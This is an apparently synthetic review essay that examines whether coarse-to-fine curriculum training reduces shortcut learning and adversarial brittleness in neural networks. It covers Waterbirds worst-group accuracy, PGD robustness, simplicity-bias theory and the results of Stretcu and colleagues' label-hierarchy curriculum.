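# Does coarse-to-fine curriculum training reduce shortcut learning and adversarial brittleness?

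## The hypothesis and the terms it needs

Coarse-to-fine curriculum training trains a machine-learning model in stages. In the coarse stage, the model works on a simplified task, with a few broad classes instead of many narrow ones, blurred images instead of sharp ones, or one broad slice of the data instead of all of it. In the fine stage, it trains on the full task, starting from the parameters it learned in the coarse stage. Researchers mostly use such schedules to raise accuracy or speed up learning. The coarse stage might also steer the model away from accidental cues and make it harder to fool. This hypothesis needs to be stated carefully because it covers several kinds of failure and several kinds of curriculum.

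### Shortcuts and core features

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under other conditions. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier learns to recognise cows from photographs in which nearly all the cows stand on grass. It can score well by detecting grass, but it then misses a cow on a beach. Testing it on held-out photographs from the same collection would not reveal the problem, because nearly all of those cows stand on grass too. The paper also describes a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network easily classified new images with the same layout, but did no better than guessing once the positions changed.

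Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, put the idea formally. Split the input into a core part c (the animal) and a spurious part s (the background), and let y be the label. Writing ⫫ for statistical independence:

- in training, y ⫫ s | c fails: the background carries information about the label that the animal lacks;
- in deployment, y ⫫ s | c holds: once the animal is known, the background adds nothing.

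The condition "once the animal is known" allows grass and cows to stay correlated after deployment, since cows will still stand in fields. The condition is awkward if the animal's appearance completely determines the label in training, because grass then adds no information there either, yet a network might still use it. Looser definitions are enough for most experiments. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model is used, and a core feature is a cue that predicts it in both.

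Training can settle on the worse rule when it minimises only training error, as Tanaka and colleagues illustrate with two models. One relies on the irrelevant feature, classifies every training point correctly and gets every test point wrong. The other misclassifies two training points but gets every test point right.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses "shortcut" only for cases where a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation, whether that correlation occurs naturally or comes from how the data were sampled. The distinction matters here because a curriculum leaves the grass in the full training data and can only change whether the model comes to depend on it. Language models have the same problem. They may rely on artifacts of their datasets, which reduces generalisation and robustness to attack, according to a review by Du, He and colleagues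 (2022), *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*.

### What "brittle" can mean

Nobody attacks the cow classifier when it fails on a beach. The data have changed, and the shortcut has stopped working.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that an attacker computes to make the model err. For example, a perturbed photograph of a cow on grass looks the same to a person, but the classifier labels it "truck". The attacker makes the change at test time and tailors it to the particular model.

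Data poisoning happens earlier, when someone plants or alters training examples. For instance, an attacker might add a small sticker to many photographs and label them all "horse", so that the trained classifier calls any cow with that sticker a horse. *DORA* (2022) distinguishes such artifacts, which attackers add on purpose as "backdoors", from those that arise naturally and go unnoticed in a dataset.

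These failures overlap, since a backdoor is in effect a shortcut that someone created deliberately. But preventing one doesn't prevent the others. For example, a model that ignores backgrounds may still misclassify a cow when the cow's own pixels are perturbed.

### How researchers measure each failure

Test images reveal shortcut learning when the cue and the content disagree. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) build such images in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. Each image has an object label and a texture label, and the match probability p sets how often the two agree in training. Conflict accuracy is the share of test images with disagreeing labels for which the model gives the object's class. In one experiment with four shapes and four textures, a small image network scored 89.4% on test images that kept the training correlation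 and 5.6% on conflict images. Random guessing would score about 25%. The much lower conflict score suggests that the model followed the wrong cue, and it chose the texture's class for 87.9% of conflict images.

Shape bias is measured on the same kind of image, but it is the share of shape choices among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. For the network above, it is 5.6 / (5.6 + 87.9), or 6%. This ratio can mislead because it excludes every answer that matches neither. In another of Park and colleagues' set-ups, with textures laid over photographs, models named the object on 30.5% of conflict images and the texture on 6.8%. Their shape bias was therefore 82%, even though they were wrong on about 70% of the images.

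Worst-group accuracy suits data that already contains a shortcut. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a widely used test set, Waterbirds, by pasting bird photographs onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Class and background together define four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four accuracies, or min over g of Acc_g(f) in the notation of Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *HSFM*. The group sizes below come from *SAGE* (2026), and the last column shows the result of applying a rule that uses only the background.

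| Group | Training images | Test images | Background-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | right |

That rule is right on 95% of the training images and half of the test images, and its worst-group accuracy is zero. Real networks do better. Sagawa and colleagues trained one in the standard way and measured 97.3% average test accuracy and 60.0% in the worst group. The network had fitted nearly all of its training images, including the rare ones, so the gap appeared only on new images.

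Robust accuracy is the accuracy that remains when an attacker may change the inputs within a stated size. A common limit is that no pixel may move by more than a small amount ε. The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, analysed in detail. It starts at the original image or at a random point within the limit, computes how the model's loss L changes with each pixel, moves every pixel one step α in the direction that raises the loss, pulls any pixel that has gone too far back inside the limit, and repeats:

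xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and Π for the projection back onto the set of allowed perturbations. PGD can fail to find an adversarial example that exists, so accuracy under PGD is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is.

Adversarial training, the usual defence, runs this search during training. Each step finds the worst allowed change δ to each example, then adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the changed example: minimise over θ the average of max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y). Mądry and colleagues reached 46% robust accuracy this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The most robust CIFAR-10 model that Bunzel (2026) lists in *VanillaBench* for ε = 8/255 has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks, and 93.6% on unaltered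 images. Across four benchmark settings, Bunzel found that adversarially trained models lost on average 3.5 to 17.5 points of ordinary accuracy compared with normally trained models of the same or a similar design. A curriculum that made models robust with a smaller loss of ordinary accuracy would be useful, but its gain in robustness would have to compare well with these figures.

### What a curriculum can coarsen

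*A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (2020) gives the original, broad definition of curriculum learning as a sequence of training criteria over the steps of training. *Curriculum Learning* (2021) describes versions that act on the data, the model or the performance measure. In practice, the term usually means showing easy examples before hard ones. Coarse-to-fine curricula simplify the task itself, in one of three places.

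A curriculum can go from coarse to fine in its labels, its inputs or its data. With labels, "cow", "goat" and "camel" are first merged into "hoofed animal", and the narrow classes return later. Stretcu, Platanios and colleagues (2021) call this a curriculum in output space in *Coarse-to-Fine Curriculum Learning*, and their algorithm groups the classes automatically. With inputs, the early images are blurred, pale or grey, and the labels stay the same. With data, the trainer sorts the examples into broad groups or sources and introduces them group by group. Toborek, Seiffarth and colleagues (2026) draw similar lines in *Disentangling Curriculum Learning in NLP*, a survey of language research. They separate reordering examples from switching between incompatible label schemes, and treat modifying individual inputs as a further case, close to data augmentation.

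Coarse-to-fine training differs from easy-to-hard ordering, so studies of ordering are only partly relevant to it. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained over 25,000 image models with the examples in easy-first, hard-first or random order. In standard training, random order did as well as any other. Easy-first order helped when training was short or the labels were noisy. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, kept data and budget fixed while fine-tuning language models on mathematics, and found no ordering that was best in every case. These results are discouraging for ordering, and they apply fairly directly to curricula over data groups. They are much less relevant to curricula that merge labels or blur images, and Wu and colleagues explicitly exclude changes of class or resolution from their study.

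Easy-first ordering may even make shortcuts worse. *Supervision-Adaptive Curriculum and Guarded Anti-Curriculum Learning for Dense Prediction* (2026), which studies models that label every pixel of an image, warns that naive versions can amplify fragile shortcuts. In Waterbirds, for example, if the easy images are the 4,555 in which bird and background match, the model trains on the 240 exceptions last.

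### The causal chain

The hypothesis that coarse-to-fine training reduces shortcut learning has three links, and it needs all of them:

1. The coarse stage hides the shortcut, so that the cue is missing or no longer predicts the label.
2. The model therefore builds its early features on core cues.
3. The fine stage keeps those features, although the shortcut is now back.

The first link depends on how the curriculum makes early training coarse. Merging cows with camels makes grass a poorer guide to the coarse class, because the camels stand on sand. If the coarse classes are instead cows with sheep and whales with seals, grass predicts the coarse class at least as well as it predicted "cow". Blur removes the blades of grass but leaves the green. Park and colleagues point out that degrading an input differs from making a cue unreliable, since a degraded image can still contain a perfectly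 predictive shortcut. A curriculum over data groups weakens the grass cue only if the first group has cows on varied backgrounds, which requires someone to know which group that is.

Different experiments test different links. Varying a cue's match probability early in training, or measuring how well the cue alone predicts the coarse label, helps test the first link. Evidence for the second comes from the model's conflict accuracy, shape bias and learned features at the end of the coarse stage. The tendency of networks to learn easy cues early is also relevant to this link. Only experiments that continue training with the shortcut present can test the third link, and Park and colleagues found that such training can rapidly overwrite an early gain. Ordinary test accuracy doesn't test any of the links. Conflict or worst-group accuracy after the fine stage tests the whole chain, but doesn't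 show which link failed.

The hypothesis needs further assumptions to cover attacks. Robust accuracy can rise only if features built on core cues also withstand small computed changes to the pixels, which no step in the chain guarantees. The curriculum can protect against poisoned data only if the coarse stage keeps out the attacker's trigger or breaks its link to the label, and the model doesn't then learn the trigger in the fine stage.

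### What a fair test compares

A curriculum changes the order of the task versions, the data the model sees, and the time it spends on each version, so attributing an effect to the order requires four comparisons.

- The full task from the start. This shows whether the curriculum helps at all, but not why.
- The same simplified and full data in shuffled order. Toborek and colleagues ask for a baseline that contains the modified examples, because blurred images might help simply as extra variety. In language-model pretraining, *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) took the data that a curriculum had used up to its best checkpoint, shuffled them and retrained. The shuffled subset beat the ordinary random baseline and the ordered version beat both, so selection and order each contributed.
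- All stages at once. For labels, this means training on coarse and fine classes together throughout, as Stretcu and colleagues did in one of their comparisons. If that works equally well, the coarse labels help and their timing doesn't matter.
- Equal training time. Stretcu and colleagues gave the curriculum and the baseline the same number of passes through the data in their comparisons on larger networks.

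A curriculum needs to be compared with more than one random order. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) reports that a random order matched or beat the curriculum's best score at three of five steps, but the comparison used only one random order, so luck could account for much of the result in either direction.

Giving both runs equal training time also makes it harder to interpret a difference in shortcut learning. If both runs last 100 passes and the curriculum spends 20 of them on the coarse task, the curriculum model trains on the full data, including the grass, for only 80. It might rely less on grass for that reason alone. A baseline that stops after 80 passes on the full task would separate the effect of less exposure from the effect of the curriculum itself.

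## What networks learn first without a curriculum

Networks tend to learn simple patterns before complex ones, even when the training examples arrive in random order. *Position* (2026), a call for more research on training dynamics, reviews the evidence. Image classifiers first learn differences between the average images of the classes, then how pixels vary together, and only later more intricate statistics. A language model's earliest predictions reflect how common each word is, and later ones reflect which words tend to follow others. The order is similar when images are split into waves. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) found that networks use the strength of the waves before their alignment, and other work finds that networks learn broad, low-frequency patterns before fine detail. Researchers call this preference for simple cues simplicity bias.

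A coarse-to-fine curriculum therefore reinforces the tendency of networks to learn the simplest cues first. That helps if the core feature is the simplest cue available. If the shortcut is simpler, the network can solve an easy first task with the shortcut alone, and the coarse stage may increase its reliance on that shortcut.

Networks can base their answers entirely on the simpler of two cues. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 test by Shah and colleagues in which each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. One class paired a 0 with a car and the other paired a 1 with a truck, so both halves predicted the label perfectly. The trained networks' answers depended entirely on the digit, and swapping the photograph changed nothing. Larger networks, ensembles and adversarial training didn't change this. However, the 2026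 paper found that networks do pick up the photograph when only their top-ranked components are examined, so a network can contain information that its answers don't reflect. Networks can also favor a simple cue when it is the weaker predictor. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that networks relied on a few low-frequency cues although the many high-frequency ones predicted the label better.

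### A proof that the shortcut comes first

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that a shortcut can win in a small artificial problem. Each example is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1:

- The first two numbers determine the label, y = −x₁x₂. It is +1 when they differ and −1 when they match, a rule known as exclusive-or or XOR. This is the core feature, and neither number predicts anything alone.
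- The third number, x₃, is the shortcut. It equals the label except in a share λ of the examples.
- The other d − 3 numbers are random noise.

The network has one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron sums its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. An output weight scales the result. All weights start small. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains both layers. Each step draws a fresh batch of examples and moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss.

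1. In a very short opening phase, each neuron's weight on x₃ takes the same sign as its output weight.
2. The shortcut weight w then grows exponentially. Since x₃ predicts the label by itself, every batch pushes w the same way, by about η(|w| + θ) per step, where η is the learning rate and θ the size of the starting weights. The core weights grow at a similar proportional rate, but the constant part of their push is smaller by a factor of roughly √d, because x₁ and x₂ help only in combination. After about log log d / η steps, the network's answer is simply x₃ on nearly all inputs.
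3. For most of training, the core feature stalls. The network already classifies the majority of examples correctly and with growing confidence, so they contribute less and less to each update. The push on the core weights shrinks exponentially as that confidence grows.

At the end of training, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% on the exceptions. By then, the network has seen enough examples to learn XOR if there had been no shortcut. The network therefore learns the shortcut first, and the shortcut then prevents it from learning the core feature.

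The proof assumes small starting weights, a wide enough network and large batches. Its most restrictive assumption is that λ shrinks faster than 1/log d, so that exceptions become vanishingly rare as d grows. The proof doesn't need this assumption until the third phase.

When a fixed share λ of examples are exceptions to the shortcut, the network can still learn the core feature. The update to the shortcut weight is proportional to 1 − λ − c, where c is the network's confidence in the shortcut, from 0 to 1. The weight therefore stops growing when c reaches 1 − λ, the shortcut's true reliability. If c goes higher, confident mistakes on the exceptions outweigh the remaining gains, and the weight shrinks. In simulations with d = 100 and a large enough λ, several neurons picked up the core feature around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. It never fully unlearned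 the shortcut, which remained in separate neurons.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove this recovery only for a single idealised neuron, where the core feature grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ). By that formula, it grows about four times as fast with 10% exceptions as with 1%. Their results also support the earlier experiments in *Complexity Matters* (2024), where Qiu, Kuang and Goel built similar data from logical functions and found that an easier shortcut delays learning of the core feature.

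Although the theorem involves no curriculum, it suggests that a coarse stage should bring λ closer to ½. The early push on the shortcut is proportional to ½ − λ, so it disappears when the cue is right only half the time. Progressive data expansion, which begins training on a small set with balanced groups, is based on a related analysis. A coarse stage that leaves out examples where the cue is wrong lowers λ and gives the shortcut a larger head start.

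Something similar happens early in training on real photographs. *Lazy vs hasty* (2022) compared ordinary networks on Waterbirds with linearised ones, whose features stay nearly fixed during training. The ordinary networks learned the majority examples faster and were more prone to the background shortcut.

### Colour before digit

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, tracked how a network learned colour and digit during training on Colored MNIST, a set of tinted handwritten digits. The task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9. In the training data, 90% of the low digits were red and 90% of the high ones were green. The network learned colour rapidly at the start, and the digit became dominant only later. Colour accounted for more of the variation in the raw pixels (25.4%) than the digit category did (16.6%).

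Adding random noise to the images made the network rely more on colour, although the noise carried no information about the label. Li and colleagues suggest that noise can obscure a feature that accounts for too little of the variation. They also suggest that a network that uses colour can fit the exceptions to the colour pattern by memorising their noise, without ever learning the digit. Curricula that degrade their early images risk the same effect, because the degradation may mainly obscure the core feature.

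Smaller batches had the opposite effect. At the end of training, the network's gradients still grouped the images by colour when each update used the whole training set, but grouped them by digit when each update used a batch of 128. Test accuracy was 97.10% with full batches and 98.06% with small ones. The test images came from the same distribution as the training data, so colour may still have predicted their labels, in which case the difference in accuracy is weak evidence about shortcuts. A curriculum that changes the batch size between stages could alter shortcut use through that change alone.

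To explain the batch effect, Li and colleagues treat each training example as a player in a game, choosing between updates that favour colour and updates that favour the digit. They prove that full-batch training leads to the shortcut, colour, and small batches lead to the core feature, the digit, assuming that separate parts of the network already handle the two cues. They found three neurons that served the digit and one that served colour in one small network, which makes the assumption plausible there but doesn't establish it for large models.

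### Which layers take up the shortcut

If early training shapes the features, it matters which layers a shortcut damages. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) divided four kinds of image network into six blocks of layers. They trained the networks on clean images, on images with a shortcut, or with some blocks learning from clean images and the rest from images with the shortcut. One shortcut was a clearly visible digit, blended into the corner of each CIFAR-10 photograph, that nearly always matched the class. Training with this digit raised one network's error on clean test images from 7.2% to 52.4%, and a more modern network's from 1.9% to 11.6%.

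They measured two effects. Shortcut encoding is the extra error that disappears when the early blocks learn from clean images while the later ones still learn from shortcut images. Core forgetting is the extra error that remains when the early blocks learn from shortcut images and the later ones from clean images. No single block accounted for either effect. Shortcut encoding happened almost entirely before the final layer, but its position varied. Networks encoded the corner digit fairly early, but when the shortcut was a person's gender in a hair-colour task, most of the encoding happened in the fifth block.

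Forgetting was concentrated in the final layer. In networks that started from pretrained features and were trained with a very common shortcut, training only that layer on clean images removed 67% to 88% of the extra error. Most of the core features were evidently still there, but the classifier had stopped using them.

This complicates the third link in the hypothesis, that the fine stage keeps the features learned in the coarse stage. A network could keep those features and still rely on the shortcut for its predictions. Retraining its final layer on clean data would show whether the features were still there.

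### What an easy first stage does

In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of an easy start. People and small networks learned to sort cartoon bugs into good and bad. The bugs had three features with two values each, giving eight kinds. A rule about one feature worked for six kinds and failed for the other two. In the curriculum, the share of exceptions rose from zero to half over five blocks of training. In the control, it stayed at a quarter. Both versions showed each kind of bug equally often overall, so only the order differed.

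The easy start did strengthen the simple rule. The curriculum networks' accuracy on exceptions fell to 21.7%, compared with a low of 44.0% in the control. By the final test, however, they were 7.1 percentage points better than the control on the exceptions and 2.4 points worse on the other bugs. The curriculum networks had just seen many exceptions, so Rubruck and colleagues retrained all the networks with an identical extra block at the end. The advantage fell from 6.3 to 4.0 points and the deficit on the other bugs disappeared. People also benefited from the curriculum. With it, 65.3% mastered both the rule and its exceptions, compared with 44.4% without it and 19.4% when the exceptions came first.

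The recovery depended on how the curriculum ended as well as on its easy start. By the last block, half of the bugs broke the rule, so following it was no better than guessing. An ordinary coarse-to-fine curriculum has no such block, because its fine stage brings back the full data, in which the shortcut is as reliable as before.

In a further experiment with the same networks, some first learned a task that one feature could solve, and others first learned an XOR task that needed two. Both groups then trained on the rule with exceptions, without a curriculum. Near the end of training, the networks that had started on the one-feature task scored 70.8% on exceptions, and the others scored 73.8%. The one-feature task had reduced the networks' internal representation of the eight bugs to roughly one dimension, compared with about three after XOR. The gap is small and the networks had only 32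 hidden neurons, but the result is direct evidence that an overly simple first task can make a later one harder to learn fully.

### Distrusting what is easy

An older method takes the opposite approach to easy examples. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, started from the assumption that a trivial solution to a hard problem is probably a shortcut. They trained a very small network first and used it to find the examples that a simple rule could master. The main network then trained with less weight on those examples. Each image's weight was

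wᵢ = 1 − p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where p is the probability that the small network gives to the correct label. An image that the small network classifies with 95% confidence gets a weight of 0.05, which the method then rescales within each batch.

Dagaev and colleagues tested this on all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. They added a shortcut to 30% of the training images. The shortcut was either a short red or blue line in the corner or a faint noise pattern specific to the class. Networks trained the ordinary way did very well when the shortcut matched the class and poorly when it was swapped. Training with the weights gave similarly high accuracy whether the shortcut was helpful, misleading or absent.

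The small network's weights separated images with the line from those without it 91.5% of the time. A large network's weights did so 70.0% of the time, no better than calling every image shortcut-free, since 70% of them were. The small network's limits were essential because the large network had also learned the ordinary images well, so its weights couldn't single out the suspicious ones.

For an easy pair such as frogs and ships, even a tiny network may learn real features of the objects, and the method then gives useful examples less weight. The method's benefit was generally smaller for easier pairs. Dagaev and colleagues acknowledge that no simple procedure guarantees a small network of the right size. Ease suggests that a cue is a shortcut but doesn't prove it, so a trainer who always distrusts easy cues will sometimes discard core features, and one who always starts with them will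 sometimes reinforce shortcuts.

### When a coarse stage can help

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to weigh a cue's simplicity against its accuracy. They treat learning as compression: a good model is cheap to describe and leaves little about the labels unexplained. On this account, a network prefers the core feature to the shortcut when

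N · (D_shortcut − D_core) > L_core − L_shortcut.

N is the number of training examples. L is the number of bits needed to describe a model that uses the cue, which in practice reflects how much data the network needs to learn the cue. D is the number of extra bits needed per example because the cue predicts the label imperfectly. If the core feature takes 10,000 more bits to describe but needs half a bit less per example, the network should switch to it at 20,000 examples. If the shortcut predicts the training labels as well as the core feature does, the left side is zero, and the network should use the shortcut if it is simpler, however much data there is.

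Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks on different amounts of Colored MNIST data. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, and when colour was less reliable, networks switched to digits with less data. They also tried a complicated shortcut, a set of watermark patterns that the network had to memorise. Networks used the digit when trained on a moderate amount of data and the watermarks when trained on more. Simplicity bias protects against shortcuts of this kind, and a coarse stage might extend the protection. However, the theory compares separate networks trained on different amounts of data, so applying it to the stages of a single training run is an extrapolation.

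A coarse stage can change either side of the inequality, by making the shortcut a worse predictor or by making the core feature easier to learn later, much as Marty and colleagues suggest pretraining does. But if the network solves the coarse task with the shortcut, the shortcut becomes easier to learn instead. A coarse stage can therefore help only if it makes the shortcut less useful than the core feature, given both accuracy and ease of learning. With Colored MNIST, showing every digit in the same grey at first would meet this condition, while blurring the digits until only their colour remained would train the network on the shortcut.

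## Training on coarse class labels first

Merging classes can weaken or strengthen a shortcut, depending on which classes are merged. The best-known label curriculum, by Stretcu and colleagues, groups classes using a network already trained on the full task, so the cues that network relies on can shape the curriculum.

"Coarse-to-fine" also refers to a different method. Ren, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Generalized Coarse-to-Fine Visual Recognition with Progressive Training*, used two models. The first makes a rough prediction, which the second receives along with the image. Early in training, the second model received the true answer instead, and the first model's output gradually replaced it. The finished system needs both models, whereas the curriculum of Stretcu and colleagues uses coarse labels only during training and produces an ordinary classifier.

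### How the algorithm builds its hierarchy

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Train a baseline network on the full task.
2. Measure how similar the classes are. The network's last layer has one list of weights per class, which it combines with the image's features to score that class. The distance between two classes is the cosine distance between their lists, which is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions.
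3. Join each class to its nearest neighbour to form clusters, then join each cluster to its nearest neighbour, and so on. The smallest cluster at least doubles in size each round, so K classes need at most about log₂ K rounds.
4. Train a new network on the broadest clusters, then on the next level down, and finally on the original classes. The parameters carry over from each level to the next.

The published hierarchy for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, has 27 clusters at the middle level and seven at the top. Most of the clusters are groupings a person might choose, such as crab with lobster and bicycle with motorcycle.

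Stretcu and colleagues also tried measuring similarity by how often the baseline confused two classes, and found two problems. If the baseline confuses willows only with palms and oaks only with pines, the two pairs look unrelated, and the four trees are grouped together only at the top of the hierarchy. If one class has far more images than the rest, the network may mistake everything for that class, so the clustering merges all the classes at once.

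The coarse levels take up little of the training. By default, they last as long as the baseline took to reach 90% of its best validation accuracy, typically 5–10% of all passes through the data. This time is divided equally among the levels. A small network on CIFAR-100 reached the full set of classes within 11 passes. For larger networks, Stretcu and colleagues chose a length between 5 and 50 passes, out of 200, by testing on held-out training images.

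### The cluster loss

The network has one output per original class from the start, and only the loss changes between levels. If p_c is the probability that the network gives to class c, and C(y) is the cluster that contains the true class y, the loss for one example is

L = −log Σ p_c, summed over all classes c in C(y).

Suppose the network assigns these probabilities to an image of a cow: cow 0.30, camel 0.20, tractor 0.40, jeep 0.10. If the coarse stage only distinguishes animals from vehicles, the loss is −ln(0.30 + 0.20) = 0.69. The ordinary loss over all four classes would be −ln 0.30 = 1.20. The coarse loss depends only on the total for animals, so it would still be 0.69 if the network had assigned 0.05 to cow and 0.45 to camel.

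The remaining 0.51 is the loss for telling cows from camels, −ln(0.30 / 0.50). *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) shows that, in general, the fine loss equals the coarse loss plus a loss for errors within each coarse class. The full task therefore already includes the coarse one, so a coarse stage adds no information about the labels and only delays training on the distinctions within each coarse class. How this delay affects the learned features is a separate theoretical question.

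Within a cluster, the formula tends to extend the lead of whichever class already scores highest, although the coarse label doesn't distinguish between the classes. In the example, gradient descent raises the cow's score by an amount proportional to 0.30 and the camel's by an amount proportional to 0.20, and it would do the same if the animal were a camel. The lead tends to keep growing until the fine stage, when the labels separate cows from camels.

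Summing the probabilities is still the standard way to train on coarse labels, according to Mohammad and Younis (2026) in *Arbor*, but they point out that it is exact only if every class in a cluster is equally likely to receive a coarse label. The curriculum meets this condition because every example has a coarse label in the coarse stage and a fine one later, but it would not if the fine stage left out some classes. Mohammad and Younis tested such a case on photographs of cars, birds and aircraft, where 90% of the labels were coarse and one class in each group never had a fine label. Seven hierarchical classifiers assigned at most 17% of the images from those classes to the right group without also naming a wrong class within it. Mohammad and Younis's corrected method did so for 76–85%.

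Stretcu and colleagues also tested a version that replaces the output layer at each level, so that only the earlier layers carry over. With a small network on CIFAR-100, this version raised accuracy by 4.0 points, compared with 3.3 for the main version. But it trains each level until progress stops, which can take up to three times as much computation.

### What the curriculum gained

The clearest results come from Shapes, an artificial dataset that Stretcu and colleagues built. Each image shows one of ten shapes in magenta, cyan or grey on a black background. The task is to identify the shape and the colour, which makes 30 classes. With 500 images per class, a small convolutional network reached 39.4% accuracy without the curriculum and 55.0% with it. The curriculum reached 52.7% when the coarse classes were made by grouping classes that the baseline network confused with each other.

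The curriculum improved accuracy only when the clusters grouped similar classes, so an easier first task was not enough by itself. Random clusters gave 39.0%, no better than the baseline. Stretcu and colleagues then reversed the distances, so that the most dissimilar classes went together. This lowered accuracy to 34.9% when the distances came from last-layer weights and left it at 39.6% when they came from confusions. These are averages over five runs, with standard errors of one to two points for the curricula.

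Gains on photographs were smaller. The last column of the table below shows the result of training on every level of the hierarchy at once. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes. The ResNets are standard image networks, and the number in each name is its layer count.

| Network and data | Baseline accuracy | Gain with curriculum | Gain with all levels at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | +0.7 | +0.1 |
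| Small network, CIFAR-100 | 35.9% | +3.3 | +0.7 |
| Small network, Tiny-ImageNet | 21.9% | +2.7 | +0.3 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 76.1% | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 65.0% | +0.1 | −0.8 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | +2.2 | +0.4 |

The curriculum helped more when there were many classes, and often helped more when data were scarce. With only 10,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images, ResNet-18 gained 4.6 points. Self-paced learning, an established method that starts with easy examples, was less consistent. On CIFAR-100, it gained 0.9 points with the small network and lost 1.7 with ResNet-50.

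Stretcu and colleagues measured neither shortcut use nor resistance to attacks. The curriculum could have raised accuracy by teaching the networks better core features or by teaching them to use backgrounds more effectively, and we can't tell which from ordinary accuracy alone.

### Whether the order matters

Training on all levels at once gave little or no benefit, which suggests that the order of the levels matters. The amount of coarse-label training could also explain the difference, because the curriculum drops coarse labels after a short time, whereas training on all levels at once keeps them until the end. Shuffling the curriculum's coarse and fine updates would change their order without changing the amount of each.

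A newer method weakens the case for training on coarse labels first. In *When Labels Have Structure*, Chan, D'Ascenzo and Cultrera di Montesano (2026) trained on all levels together with a different loss. Their network has an output for every group as well as every class, and each group's probability includes those of all its members. The target is also spread over the levels, with perhaps 70% on "cow" and the rest on broader groups such as "animal". On CIFAR-100, this raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 76.5% to 77.9%, a slightly larger gain than the curriculum achieved with the same design. The average gain over six network designs on this dataset was 1.1 points. Gains were much larger on aircraft and bird photographs, which brought the average over all three datasets to 4.66 points.

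There are two reasons to read this result more cautiously. For each network and dataset, Chan and colleagues compared the best of six runs using their loss with the best of four using the ordinary loss. Softer targets may also explain part of the gain. On the bird photographs, ordinary label smoothing, which spreads a little of the target over all classes and ignores the hierarchy, beat the basic version of their loss in three of the six networks. Still, the result shows that coarse labels can raise accuracy without a coarse stage. In the earlier experiments, training on all levels at once may have done poorly partly because of how Stretcu and colleagues combined the losses.

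In *CLOG-CD*, Abbas, Gaber and Abdelsamea (2025) tested the effect of order more directly by training in both directions. They used four sets of medical images and automatically split each diagnosis into up to five subclasses. One run went from the original diagnoses to ever finer subclasses, and the other went from the finest subclasses back to the diagnoses. Fine-to-coarse training was more accurate in 14 of 16 comparisons across two network designs, with and without data augmentation. For brain tumours, one network reached 92.2% accuracy with fine-to-coarse training and 77.6% with coarse-to-fine, compared with 90.9% for the baseline.

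This comparison is unfair to the coarse-to-fine run, which finished on a more detailed task than the one in the test. Its subclass predictions then had to be merged back into diagnoses, while the other run had just been trained on the diagnoses themselves. In Stretcu and colleagues' curriculum, by contrast, the last stage is always the target task. The medical results show that coarse-to-fine order has no automatic advantage, but they don't show that the reverse order would beat it on CIFAR-100. Abbas and colleagues got their best results by moving back and forth between the levels. However, they tested the network after each stage and reported the best result, which inflates those figures.

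A staged curriculum also failed to help in a task far from image classification. Starace and Soule (2025), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, trained a network to infer which of nine moral outlooks, from "lawful good" to "chaotic evil", an AI agent had been assigned, based on its actions in a simulated world. The curriculum began with pairs of opposites and added the other outlooks in stages. The network reached 28.2% accuracy with the curriculum and 29.3% when trained on all nine at once, a gap no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The early stages left classes out instead of merging them, so this isn't a replication of the label curriculum.

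Starace and Soule also tried freezing the early layers in later stages, which prevents the fine stage from overwriting what those layers learned in the coarse stage. Freezing reduced accuracy to 11.6%, about the level of random guessing. The features from the first stages were evidently too limited for the full task, at least when only the remaining layers could change.

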